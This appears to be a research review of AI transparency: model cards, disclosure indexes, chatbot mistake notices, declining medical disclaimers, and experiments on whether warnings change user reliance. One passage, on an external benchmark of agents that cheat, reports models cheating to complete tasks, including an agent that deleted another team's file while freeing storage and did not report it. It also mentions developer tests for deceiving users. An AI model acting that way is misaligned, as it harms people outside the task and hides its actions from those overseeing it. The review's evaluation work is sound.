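The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies averaged about 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information and can use more of it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risk, so it has more reason than a consumer to ask for evidence before it signs a contract, such as where the training data came from.

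Part of the gap between the business-focused companies and the others could come from the scoring, because all four business-focused companies filled in their own reports and most of the others didn't. The gap remains among companies that filled in their own reports, where Google, OpenAI and Meta average 36, but that comparison covers just seven companies. Amazon also sells to businesses and scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee a good score.

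### Did disclosure really decline?

The average score fell 17 points in a year, from 58 in the 2024 edition. Much of this fall may have nothing to do with what companies disclosed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same; 55 were new, and the researchers reworked the other 36. They also made some indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

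The list of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged about 22 points. The nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points on average, and that includes the effect of the new indicators. The 2024 average had risen from 37 in 2023 largely because of a change in method: the researchers began asking companies for reports, and the companies used them to publish new information.

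Some declines survive these objections. Wan and colleagues compared what the same companies disclosed on the same topics in both years:

- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of words) and gave nothing in 2025.
- OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power.
- Meta had listed categories of harmful behavior that it tried to prevent in Llama 2, and published no such list for Llama 4.
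- OpenAI had described how it enforced its usage rules in a full paragraph of the GPT-4 card. The o3 card was much sparser on the subject.

Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with its model card for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies its researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

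This is good evidence that several companies became more secretive in 2025, but mostly about how they build their models and enforce their rules. Meta's missing list is the example most closely related to disclosing limits. None of the examples involves a company that stopped publishing error rates.

xAI, which met none of the risk indicators in 2025, published its first extensive model card with Grok 4.6 in August 2026. The system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected in September contain plenty of material. For readers, the main difficulty with the biggest developers may now be making sense of what they publish.

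### Comparing one card with another

A hospital could read the model cards for OpenAI's and Google's latest models and still not know which makes fewer mistakes. Campsie and colleagues explain that developers often run different tests, and that even when they report the same test, they may have used different versions of it or allowed the model different tools or amounts of reasoning. Anthropic's political bias test had this problem on a small scale because some models had a system prompt and others didn't. The cards also differ in purpose, with some mostly covering capabilities and others giving more space to safety tests or the decision to release the model.

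Developers have some good reasons for choosing their own tests. They often write new ones because the old ones no longer measure the risks they care about, or because every leading model now scores near the top. Requiring everyone to use the same tests for years would make the cards easy to compare but less informative. But the current freedom also lets a developer choose tests that suit its model, whether deliberately or not.

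Even one company's cards can be hard to compare. In September, OpenAI called one of its two tests of whether Astra deceives users "Coding Deception". A month later, the corresponding heading in its card update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), was "Blocker Deception", so a reader has to work out whether the test itself changed. The position of the assessment of catastrophic capabilities also changed, from section 10 of the Astra card to near the front of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November.

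An outsider can instead run the same test on every developer's models. Gray Swan, a security startup, does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in early December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, cheat to complete them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan put the models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. In one scenario, the user asked an agent to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

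Gray Swan's results allow comparisons that nobody could have made from the developers' own cards. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. Rates also varied widely among Google's own models, with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so a customer could infer little about a model's cheating rate from knowing only that Google made it.

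The tracker is still far from complete. At launch, the cheating benchmark covered 20 models, and Gray Swan had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but only eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this means outsiders can't judge whether the scenarios are fair, as they can with the political bias questions that Anthropic released. The cheating rate also doesn't measure how often an agent gets its facts wrong.

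### Do the admissions reach users?

A disclosure in a system card or company filing is useful to customers only if some version of it also appears in something they read. Anthropic's planned public share offering provided an unusual chance to check whether this happens, because companies must describe their risks to investors in a prospectus. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs from page 30 to page 123.

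Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, picked six risks from Anthropic's investor prospectus that she thought would matter to a user, a parent or a business customer, and looked for each on the company's other pages. She gave two points if the same specific fact appeared on a page meant for those people, one if they got a weaker version or the fact appeared only in a research post, and none if she found it only in the prospectus. Anthropic scored 6 out of 12, having disclosed one risk to those readers in full, four in part, and one only in the prospectus.

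Hallucination was the risk that did reach Anthropic's users. According to Ball, the company's help page on wrong answers names the problem, explains why it happens and tells people to check high-stakes advice. Ball points out that most AI companies already disclose this risk. The facts least visible to users concerned Anthropic's own history. Its page on age rules describes systems for detecting users under 18, while its prospectus tells investors that minors have got past those systems. Anthropic described four cybersecurity incidents in a research post in September, but the two help pages Ball discusses are months older and so don't mention them.

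The score is weak evidence because Ball chose the six risks and designed the grading. She gave a research post one point even when it had more detail than the prospectus, and says this rule lowered Anthropic's score on two of the six risks. With full marks on those two, Anthropic would have scored 8 out of 12. The age page is stronger evidence because the gap there doesn't depend on a scoring rule.

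In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that no single report can serve investors, governments and researchers, because they make different decisions. They also want companies to report the same topics in the same way each year, so that readers can compare reports. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that published draft recommendations on corporate disclosure in 2026, and Allison-Hope is a consultant who counts it among his clients. The recommendations cover financial, sustainability and other public reports, and are meant to help companies identify which facts about AI are material.

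But their own standard counts against the age page. In formal reporting, a fact is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decisions. A parent deciding whether to let a 13-year-old use the family computer unsupervised would want to know that the age checks have failed before. One sentence on the age page would be enough, and she wouldn't need 93 pages of risk factors.

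### A card that specialists could use

In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card that came close to the original idea. It describes a single-purpose image classifier that estimates whether a picture is previously unidentified child sexual abuse material. Technology companies, governments and charities use such classifiers to filter uploads and decide which reports to look at first. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that these groups have depended on a handful of classifiers whose makers published almost nothing about how well they worked. Margaret Mitchell, who led the 2019 proposal for model cards, is a coauthor of the paper.

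OpenAI broke down the results by estimated age, race and sex, which revealed a racial gap that an overall detection rate would not have shown. The classifier's main signal caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged "Black", compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, specialists who know from such figures where the classifier tends to fail can decide how suspicious an image must look before the system flags it, and when to bring in a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more abuse but produces more false alarms, and OpenAI published substantial detail on that tradeoff. Researchers and funders can also see where better data would help most. Rodriguez and colleagues cite evidence that racial bias in other kinds of image recognition fell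 after greater transparency.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that fear of criticism and legal liability discourages companies from publishing figures like OpenAI's. Those figures look bad, and OpenAI's competitors have published nothing to compare them with, so the most open company could end up with the worst reputation even if its classifier is the best. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap, but they also expect it to find the cause and show improvement.

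Chatbot developers can't copy this card exactly, because chatbots do many tasks, often with no agreed right answer. They could publish error rates for common uses with checkable answers, such as finding citations or reading a drug label, and break them down by language or type of question. If a librarian knew that a chatbot invented one in ten legal citations but rarely got publication dates wrong, they would know to check the citations.

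## What do users see during a conversation, and how often do they question it?

Besides system cards, developers disclose limits through on-screen notices and cautions inside the answers. The user's next message gives researchers a rough idea of whether the user questioned what they read.

### The notices on the screen

The main chatbots show almost the same notice. ChatGPT's wording in 2025 was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", according to Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong*. Gemini's permanent footnote is "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", as quoted in BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*. A blogger's collection of such notices, *AI Disclaimers* (2024), gives Claude's as "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses" and reports none on Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search.

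The notice most often appears under the text box, where Microsoft puts it for Copilot. Anthropic puts Claude's under the answer, near the buttons for copying it. TechMagic's *AI patterns library*, a design company's collection of interface examples, recommends this position because people will see the notice as they copy the text. That sounds plausible, but a notice under every answer may become just as easy to ignore as one under the text box.

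Gemini's notice has become less specific. In June 2024 Google warned that Gemini might get things wrong "including about people", but the later footnote doesn't mention any particular subject. For Google's search engine, however, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) reported that the company was testing a much larger notice under its AI summaries, with advice to check information in multiple places and a button to learn more.

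The companies' help pages give better advice than the notices. OpenAI suggests treating ChatGPT's output as a first draft and opening the links it cites. In *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, Anthropic tells users not to treat Claude as a "singular source of truth" and to read the web pages it cites, because its summary may leave out important context. Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* uses the phrase "will make mistakes", which is blunter than the footnote's "can make mistakes". But users have to leave the conversation to read any of this.

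In 2023, a footer in ChatGPT warned that the chatbot "may produce inaccurate information". Willison called this a massive understatement, since ChatGPT could invent a falsehood and then make up more to support it. He argued that one sentence could not prepare people for this, and proposed putting tips in the conversation itself.

Google's Gemini has a button that checks an answer against Google Search. It is more useful than a footer because it highlights individual statements, which can help users decide which parts of an answer to doubt. Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* explains that a green highlight means the search found content similar to the statement, while orange means it found content that differs, or nothing relevant. An orange statement could therefore be false or just obscure, and a green one could repeat a popular mistake. Users also have to press the button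 first, and those most likely to do so are probably the ones who already have doubts.

In *Google Gemini*, an entry in a library of design examples, Microsoft presents Gemini's notice as a possible way to reduce overreliance, but adds that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them with users.

### The decline of "I'm not a doctor"

A model can also include a caution in its answer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models do this when people ask for medical help. The Stanford-led team compiled 500 questions that people commonly type into search engines and health sites, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. They also paired 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin with simple questions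 such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

Between February and April 2025, the researchers sent every question three times to 17 models and every image three times to 14 models, with many models in both groups. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

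| Year of the model | Models given the questions | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure is a weak starting point because it comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and mostly from one subject. The model gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health and 0.3% of those on medication safety. The 2024 average is also fragile because most of it comes from one Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had a disclaimer rate of 57.2%.

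Comparing successive models from one company gives better evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, gave disclaimers for 34% of the mammograms. The rate was 11.7% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, 1.7% for the August version and zero for the November one.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost none, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for 68.8% of the X-rays and about a quarter of the mammograms and skin photographs. The simple average for these four models is about 10%. Unlike Google, the other three companies had practically stopped giving disclaimers with images by 2025.

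The team accessed the models through APIs, so it did not measure the notices in the companies' apps. A ChatGPT user who got a medical answer without a disclaimer would still have had the app's standard notice about mistakes on screen.

### Why did the disclaimers go?

Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI, says in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that companies competing for users might be dropping disclaimers to win more trust. He said that without disclaimers, people will worry less about false medical advice, and that this is increasing usage.

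The other explanation is that the models improved, which made blanket disclaimers less useful. Sharma and colleagues found that models that read images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). But newer models tend to be more accurate, so the same correlation could have appeared if companies had removed disclaimers purely to attract customers.

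Better image reading also doesn't guarantee safer advice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) identified 15,555 health conversations among real ChatGPT chats from four countries in the Global South and scored the safety of the answers. The share of high-risk answers rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have brought harder questions to the later models, so the rise doesn't prove that the models got worse, but it makes it hard to argue that disclaimers went away because the advice had become safe.

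The argument about blanket disclaimers is stronger, since they have the same weakness as a fixed notice. But the old disclaimers did vary somewhat with the image. GPT-4 Turbo gave them for 52% of the mammograms with the most suspicious features, compared with its average of 34%. This gave patients some indication of how serious the image might be, though not of whether the model had read it correctly. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimers seems more valuable than including one in every answer.

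Either or both explanations could be right, but nobody outside the companies can tell, because the companies haven't published the training decisions behind the change.

More recent results are less uniform. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put mental health questions to 41 models from eight developers and collected 35,055 answers. They described each of 19 cases once each from the viewpoint of a clinician, a relative and the patient. A grading model found a statement such as "I'm not a doctor" in 11% of the answers. The rate was below 2% for 21 models and 91% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus. It showed no clear pattern by developer or model generation.

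OpenAI's GPT-5 models almost never gave such a disclaimer, but disclaimers have not disappeared everywhere. xAI's Grok 4.3 gave one in more than half of its answers to patients and relatives, although Grok 3 had given none in the earlier study. The two studies used different questions and different ways of detecting disclaimers, so the increase doesn't establish that xAI changed its approach.

Advice to consult a professional, which the earlier study left out, was far more common. Flathers and colleagues' grader found it in 85% of answers, including 95% of those for patients and relatives and 66% of those for clinicians. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because in a sample that people also checked, the grader found such advice in 85% of answers and the human coders found it in 74%.

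This advice gives a patient a useful next step, but it doesn't quite disclose the model's limits. Someone who reads "ask your doctor about sertraline" could reasonably assume that the suggestion is sound and that she only needs a prescription.

### What people type next

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people respond to chatbots' answers in real conversations. They collected 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message from two public collections. They took English exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity from ShareChat, which contains conversations that people made public. They also used the English exchanges from the United States in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations recorded with users' consent.

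They asked a language model to label each reply. It first set aside replies that did not engage with a checkable claim or recommendation, which left 368,644 qualifying pairs. Suppose a chatbot has answered that, according to an agency's official notice, applications close on Friday. The labels work as follows:

- **Checking:** the user asks for evidence, an explanation of the grounds or confirmation, without offering a different answer. "Where does it say that?" is an example.
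- **Challenging:** the user disputes the answer or offers a correction, such as "The notice says Monday". A reply that both asks for a source and corrects the answer counts as challenging.
- **Accepting:** the user carries on without visibly doing either. She doesn't have to say that she agrees.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the qualifying answers. A human reviewer examined samples of the labels and agreed with 81% of those for accepting, 89% for checking and 92% for challenging. The 28.7% figure is approximate because Biswas and Lin used only one reviewer and did not measure how many checks and challenges the labelling model missed.

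This kind of checking is also weaker than verifying a claim against another source, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" is consulting the same system that made the claim.

Conversations varied widely around this average. Among those with at least five qualifying exchanges, the most skeptical tenth had rates of about 71% or more. Such conversations were much more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%). A likely reason is that users often discover bad technical advice when they try it. For example, a programmer runs the suggested code, gets an error and reports it. Because she believed the answer until it failed, her challenge may have little to do with caution.

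### Naming a source without showing it

Users in these conversations rarely saw a link. Biswas and Lin found language that appealed to outside authority, such as research, reports or experts, in 31.9% of the qualifying answers, but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. Answers that appealed to authority were hardly more likely to include a link than other answers.

The search for appeals to authority matched phrases, and a human reviewer judged only 67% of a sample of about 20 matches to be correct. Applying that rate to all the matches lowers the figure from 31.9% to about 21%. The figure for links probably understates what people saw, because the saved conversations may omit source panels that were on the screen. Perplexity, for example, routinely displays its sources, but only 0.5% of its saved answers contain a written-out web address.

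Even so, a gap this large is concerning, because people who take "research suggests" as a sign of reliability are trusting the chatbot based on evidence they often can't inspect.

### Hedges and checking

Users were slightly more likely to check an answer when it expressed uncertainty with words such as "may be". Biswas and Lin compared these hedged answers with unhedged ones, adjusting for the opening topic, the model, the length of the answer and its place in the conversation. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high after a hedged answer. For example, if users checked 12 unhedged answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check about 13 hedged answers for every 100 they accepted. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high after a hedged answer.

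Hedging was the only feature of an answer that was measurably more strongly linked to checking than to challenging, and the difference was small (6%). The difference was larger in technical help, where users checked hedged answers slightly more often and challenged them less often, perhaps because someone who reads "this may be a driver problem" is more inclined to ask how to find out than to object.

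Disclaimers were more strongly linked to both reactions, at 1.47 for checking and 1.67 for challenging. But the wording of an answer was a poor predictor of what the user did next. Biswas and Lin's predictions from the features of the answer alone scored 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their predictions from the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored slightly higher, at 0.59.

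### What the records leave out

A user can doubt an answer and carry on without saying so. If she looks it up in another tab, finds that it is right and asks her next question, Biswas and Lin would count that as accepting the answer. Such checking may be common. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), about 75% of those asked about checking said they do it at least some of the time.

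The data exclude the final answer in every conversation because no message follows it. They therefore leave out people who read one answer and act on it, and these may be the people whose reliance matters most.

These conversations also do not come from typical users. People choose which chats to publish, and they probably publish fewer about private matters such as a rash or an unpaid debt. The WildChat users knew that researchers would see what they typed.

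Biswas and Lin did not test whether the answers were correct, so it is unclear whether 28.7% is a good rate. In the earlier example of 100 answers with 20 errors, a user who questioned 29 answers might have caught all 20 errors or none.

The link between hedging and checking may also not be causal. Models may hedge more on difficult questions, and users may question the answers to those however the model words them. The adjustment for topic uses only the first message of each conversation, so it can't remove differences in difficulty between one question and the next. To learn whether hedging makes people check, researchers would have to randomly assign them to see the same answer with or without the hedge.

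## Do warnings change what users believe or do?

Several teams have run randomized experiments on warnings. Most tested general warnings, such as the notice under ChatGPT's text box, and a few tested specific ones.

### The standard notice

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the wording of ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three patient descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. The student then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that always disagreed and explained why the other diagnosis was correct. A randomly chosen group was shown the warning prominently alongside the feedback. All students could then change their diagnoses. Those shown the warning did so 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the others.

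This is weaker evidence against the notice than the paper's title suggests. Kıyak and colleagues wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so students who followed ChatGPT weren't making a mistake that the notice could have prevented. The students also gave the advice about half the weight that people gave to advisers in earlier experiments of this kind. Kıyak and colleagues suspect that the students already thought too little of ChatGPT as an adviser for a warning to make much difference.

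The estimate is also imprecise. The odds of a student changing a diagnosis could plausibly have been anywhere from about half as high with the notice to 2.6 times as high. The notice may also have made students think harder. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of students with the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those without it. But this difference could be due to chance. If the notice had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time (p = 0.059).

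A German experiment published in 2026 measured opinions rather than decisions. The researchers asked 508 adults to imagine a friend who wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles, and showed them a conversation about this with a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. One group also read a warning that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made ChatAI seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's existing attitudes to chatbots predicted their ratings far better than the warning did.

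Fifty-five percent of participants failed a question that checked whether they remembered the information about ChatAI's data. Excluding them didn't substantially change the results, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. The sunscreen information was correct, so participants would have been worse off if the warning had made them disbelieve it.

Henestrosa (2025), in *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, reports three experiments on longer warnings that she ran with Joachim Kimmerle. People read a short introduction to AI writing tools, then one or two articles on a scientific subject that an AI had supposedly written. Some introductions only described the technology, while others also explained its limitations, such as language models' lack of real understanding. The text about limitations didn't significantly lower the overall credibility of the articles in any of the experiments.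 In the last experiment, a group that received no introduction gave ratings no different from those of the group that read the basic description. In their paper on the experiments, *Always Check Important Information!*, Henestrosa and Kimmerle conclude that disclaimers alone don't affect how people perceive AI-generated text.

Two of these experiments took place in November 2021 and July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when few participants would have had their own experience of AI mistakes to compare with the warning. Henestrosa and Kimmerle also had to exclude many participants, including 284 of 657 in the first experiment who gave the wrong answer when asked what the introduction had emphasized. Excluding them should have made an effect easier to find, because the remaining participants had taken in the introduction, but it could also have left groups that were no longer comparable.

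These experiments are fairly good evidence that a general warning barely changes people's opinion of a chatbot or its text. They don't show whether such a warning helps anyone avoid an error, because none of them measured how often people accepted wrong answers.

### A reminder at the end of each reply

*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, describes a spring 2024 test of disclaimers that included wrong answers partly by accident. The researchers gave students on a database course at a Canadian university an AI tutor built on GPT-4 for an assignment, which 199 students completed. The students answered a difficult multiple-choice question alone, then could revise their answer with the tutor's help. For one group, the researchers instructed the tutor to end every reply with a disclaimer, such as a reminder to verify the information because it might not know the full context.

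The tutor was bad at this question. After using it, students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 but became more confident in their answers. Those who got the reminders lost 0.05 marks, while the others lost 0.14.

This is the most encouraging result for a general warning in real use, but it is only suggestive. The difference in marks narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06, where the threshold is 0.05). Students with reminders also changed fewer parts of their answers, an average of 1.04 against 1.26, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Because so much of the tutor's advice was bad, anything that made students ignore it would have protected their marks. The reminders may have worked like the warning in the earlier example of 100 answers, which made the user reject a fifth of them at random. Rejecting advice at random would look like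 a success here, but it would lower students' marks on a question where the tutor was right.

The students' ratings of the tutor's trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the two groups. If the reminders had an effect, they changed what students did without changing their attitude much. Students with reminders wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22. Bo and colleagues suggest that the reminders may have led them to explain their questions more fully.

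The same experiment included a different type of disclosure. Before using the tutor, some students read the instructions the researchers had given it, or a summary of what it would and wouldn't help with. Reading this raised their ratings of how helpful the tutor would be, but after use their ratings fell further than other students' did (by 1.28 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.83). Describing what a chatbot is for can evidently raise users' expectations, even if the description includes restrictions.

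Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, dealt with the problem of one-sided advice by giving people right and wrong advice equally often on the main task. They recruited 400 people online to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. People answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. One group saw the plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, worded much like the one in the classroom. A third saw colored highlights on words for which the model's confidence was lower, and a fourth got advice that implied the answer without stating it.

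To measure appropriate reliance, the researchers took the cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer. They divided the share of helpful advice that people followed by the share of unhelpful advice that they followed:

appropriate reliance ratio = (share of helpful advice followed) ÷ (share of unhelpful advice followed)

A ratio of 1 means that people were no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the example of 100 answers, the user who rejects a fifth of them at random accepts 80% of both the right and the wrong answers, which gives a ratio of 1. The user who follows the signal accepts 75 of the 80 right answers and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, a ratio of 3.75.

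Of the three aids, only the reminder raised this ratio significantly on the LSAT questions, and none did on the jars. The highlights and the implied answers tended to reduce people's use of both good and bad advice.

The ratio is flawed because it can rise when people simply become more cautious about all advice. Someone who follows 80% of correct advice and 60% of incorrect advice has a ratio of 1.33. If she becomes warier and follows 40% of the correct advice and 20% of the incorrect, her ratio rises to 2. Yet out of 100 pieces of correct advice and 100 of incorrect, she makes the right decision 120 times in both cases. General caution doesn't explain the LSAT result, because people who saw the reminder followed more of the correct advice as well as less of the incorrect advice. Still, the experiment used only two LSAT questions, and people who saw the reminder did not get significantly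 more answers right than those who saw plain advice.

Across all the groups, people got 36% of the LSAT questions right on their own and 46% right after seeing the advice. They would have got 62% right if they had always kept their own correct answers and followed correct advice.

Perhaps a reminder helps with a logic question but not with a jar of beans because people can check advice on a logic question by rereading the passage, while most of the beans in a photograph are hidden. Students in the database course could consult lecture material, but the medical students had cases they could not settle by rereading. If this explanation is right, a reminder to check is useful mainly to people who have a way of checking. But these experiments were not designed to test it, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

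### Doubting AI and still believing the falsehood

Even if a warning makes people more skeptical of AI, they may still believe its false claims. Blanchard and colleagues report that in an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025), discrediting AI as a source beforehand lowered people's trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of its specific falsehoods.

Someone can sincerely agree that AI often gets things wrong and still find nothing to object to in a clear, plausible paragraph it wrote. To reject a claim in that paragraph, she needs a reason to doubt that specific claim, and a low opinion of AI in general doesn't provide one.

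All 18 studies in the table by Blanchard and colleagues measure reliance, but only six measure verification, only two measure skepticism, and none measures both verification and skepticism. So when a warning has no effect on reliance, researchers usually can't tell whether people overlooked it, felt doubtful but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

These failures call for different remedies. A larger notice might help people who overlooked it, but it would not help people who already doubted the answer and found checking too much trouble. A link to the source would help them more. According to the review, source citations are associated with less reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier. Explanations without sources can increase people's reliance on both right and wrong answers.

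Researchers can learn more about what people are thinking by watching them work. The review describes a study in which Liu and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers to 77 people, who used it for a quiz, article summaries and trip planning. The people who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs, and some hesitated over false information before accepting it. A researcher who had only given them a questionnaire about doubt might have taken that hesitation as a sign that a warning had worked.

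### Explaining the risks in detail

The standard notice might fail because it says so little. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with much fuller explanations in an experiment on health information, which randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups.

The baseline group saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat window. The other four groups first went through a series of cards that each described a risk, gave an example conversation about health and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one example, a user asks how to prepare for starting a family with a partner, and the chatbot's reply assumes the partner is a husband. Two of the groups read about general risks of language models and two about risks specific to health. In each pair, one group also read about how the models work, for instance that they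 generate text by probability and often can't trace where a statement came from.

Everyone then saw the same five conversations, with unedited GPT-5.2 answers to questions about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards, people who had read the cards rated their trust in chatbots for health information at 2.73 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 in the baseline group. The difference is 0.45 standard deviations (d = −0.45), which means that about two-thirds of the baseline group trusted chatbots more than the average card reader did.

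The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones (d = −0.26), although both sets used examples about health. The extra cards on how models work may have lowered trust a little further, but that result was not statistically significant (p = 0.071).

Card readers were no more confident than the baseline group about deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions, although Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to increase this confidence. Card readers averaged 3.85 out of 5 and the baseline group 3.97, a difference that could be chance. People's written comments suggest why the cards may not have helped. Many concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely wrote what they would verify or how.

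In the baseline group, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident in their own judgment about when to use them, so losing some confidence could be an improvement for them. The cards brought their trust and confidence closer to those of better-informed participants. Only the better-informed participants became more confident after reading the cards, and people who dislike analytical thinking tended to lose confidence.

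These differences between people are less certain than the main result. The researchers measured knowledge with two quiz questions and made ten such comparisons, enough that some are likely to look significant by chance. Only the link between knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) remains significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

The cards also affected some uses of a chatbot more than others. Zhou and colleagues asked people how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and how comfortable they would be using a traditional search engine for five tasks, and compared the answers:

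| Task | Change in preference for a chatbot over search (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with an impairment or condition | −0.30 | Yes |
| Answering medical questions | −0.29 | Yes |
| Therapeutic support | −0.25 | Narrowly not |
| Healthy lifestyle advice | −0.11 | No |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | No |

Companionship was the only task for which people in all five groups preferred chatbots over search. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value a companion for being available and not judging them, and that warnings about accuracy have little bearing on that. Developers who want to warn people about the risks of emotional dependence will probably need a different message.

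This experiment shows that a detailed disclosure can lower trust, which shorter ones mostly had not done. It doesn't show whether the lower trust was better justified, because Zhou and colleagues did not sort the GPT-5.2 answers into right and wrong or measure whether people accepted the right ones and rejected the wrong ones. They describe the cards as a corrective for misplaced trust because the least informed participants moved closer to the best informed. But the best informed could also be too trusting or too suspicious, and checking this would require knowing how often the chatbot is right.

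The cards are also hard to imagine in an ordinary app, because people had to wait five seconds on each one, rate its importance, say whether they already knew the information and then write a short reflection. They answered the trust questions soon after reading a long list of a chatbot's failures. The researchers didn't tell them the study's purpose, but many could have guessed it, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

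### Telling people where the errors are

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tried a more practical kind of specific warning. They gave people working on tasks with an AI system's help short descriptions of how the system behaved, including where it tended to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately in three domains.

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Cabrera and his coauthors measured whether people caught the errors, so their experiment is better evidence that a disclosure can improve decisions. Their disclosure was also more specific. It described the cases in which the system usually fails, so people could check whether the case in front of them was similar. Zhou's card warned that chatbots can sound overconfident, which applies to nearly every answer, so readers had to work out when it mattered.

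Warning users about the kind of answer a chatbot often gets wrong helps more when its errors are concentrated in that kind. Suppose that 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, and that 20 of the 100 are citations, 12 of which are wrong. A user with time to check 20 answers would catch 4 errors on average by choosing at random, but 12 if she knew to check the citations. If the errors were spread evenly, only 4 of the citations would be wrong, so the warning would not help her catch more errors.

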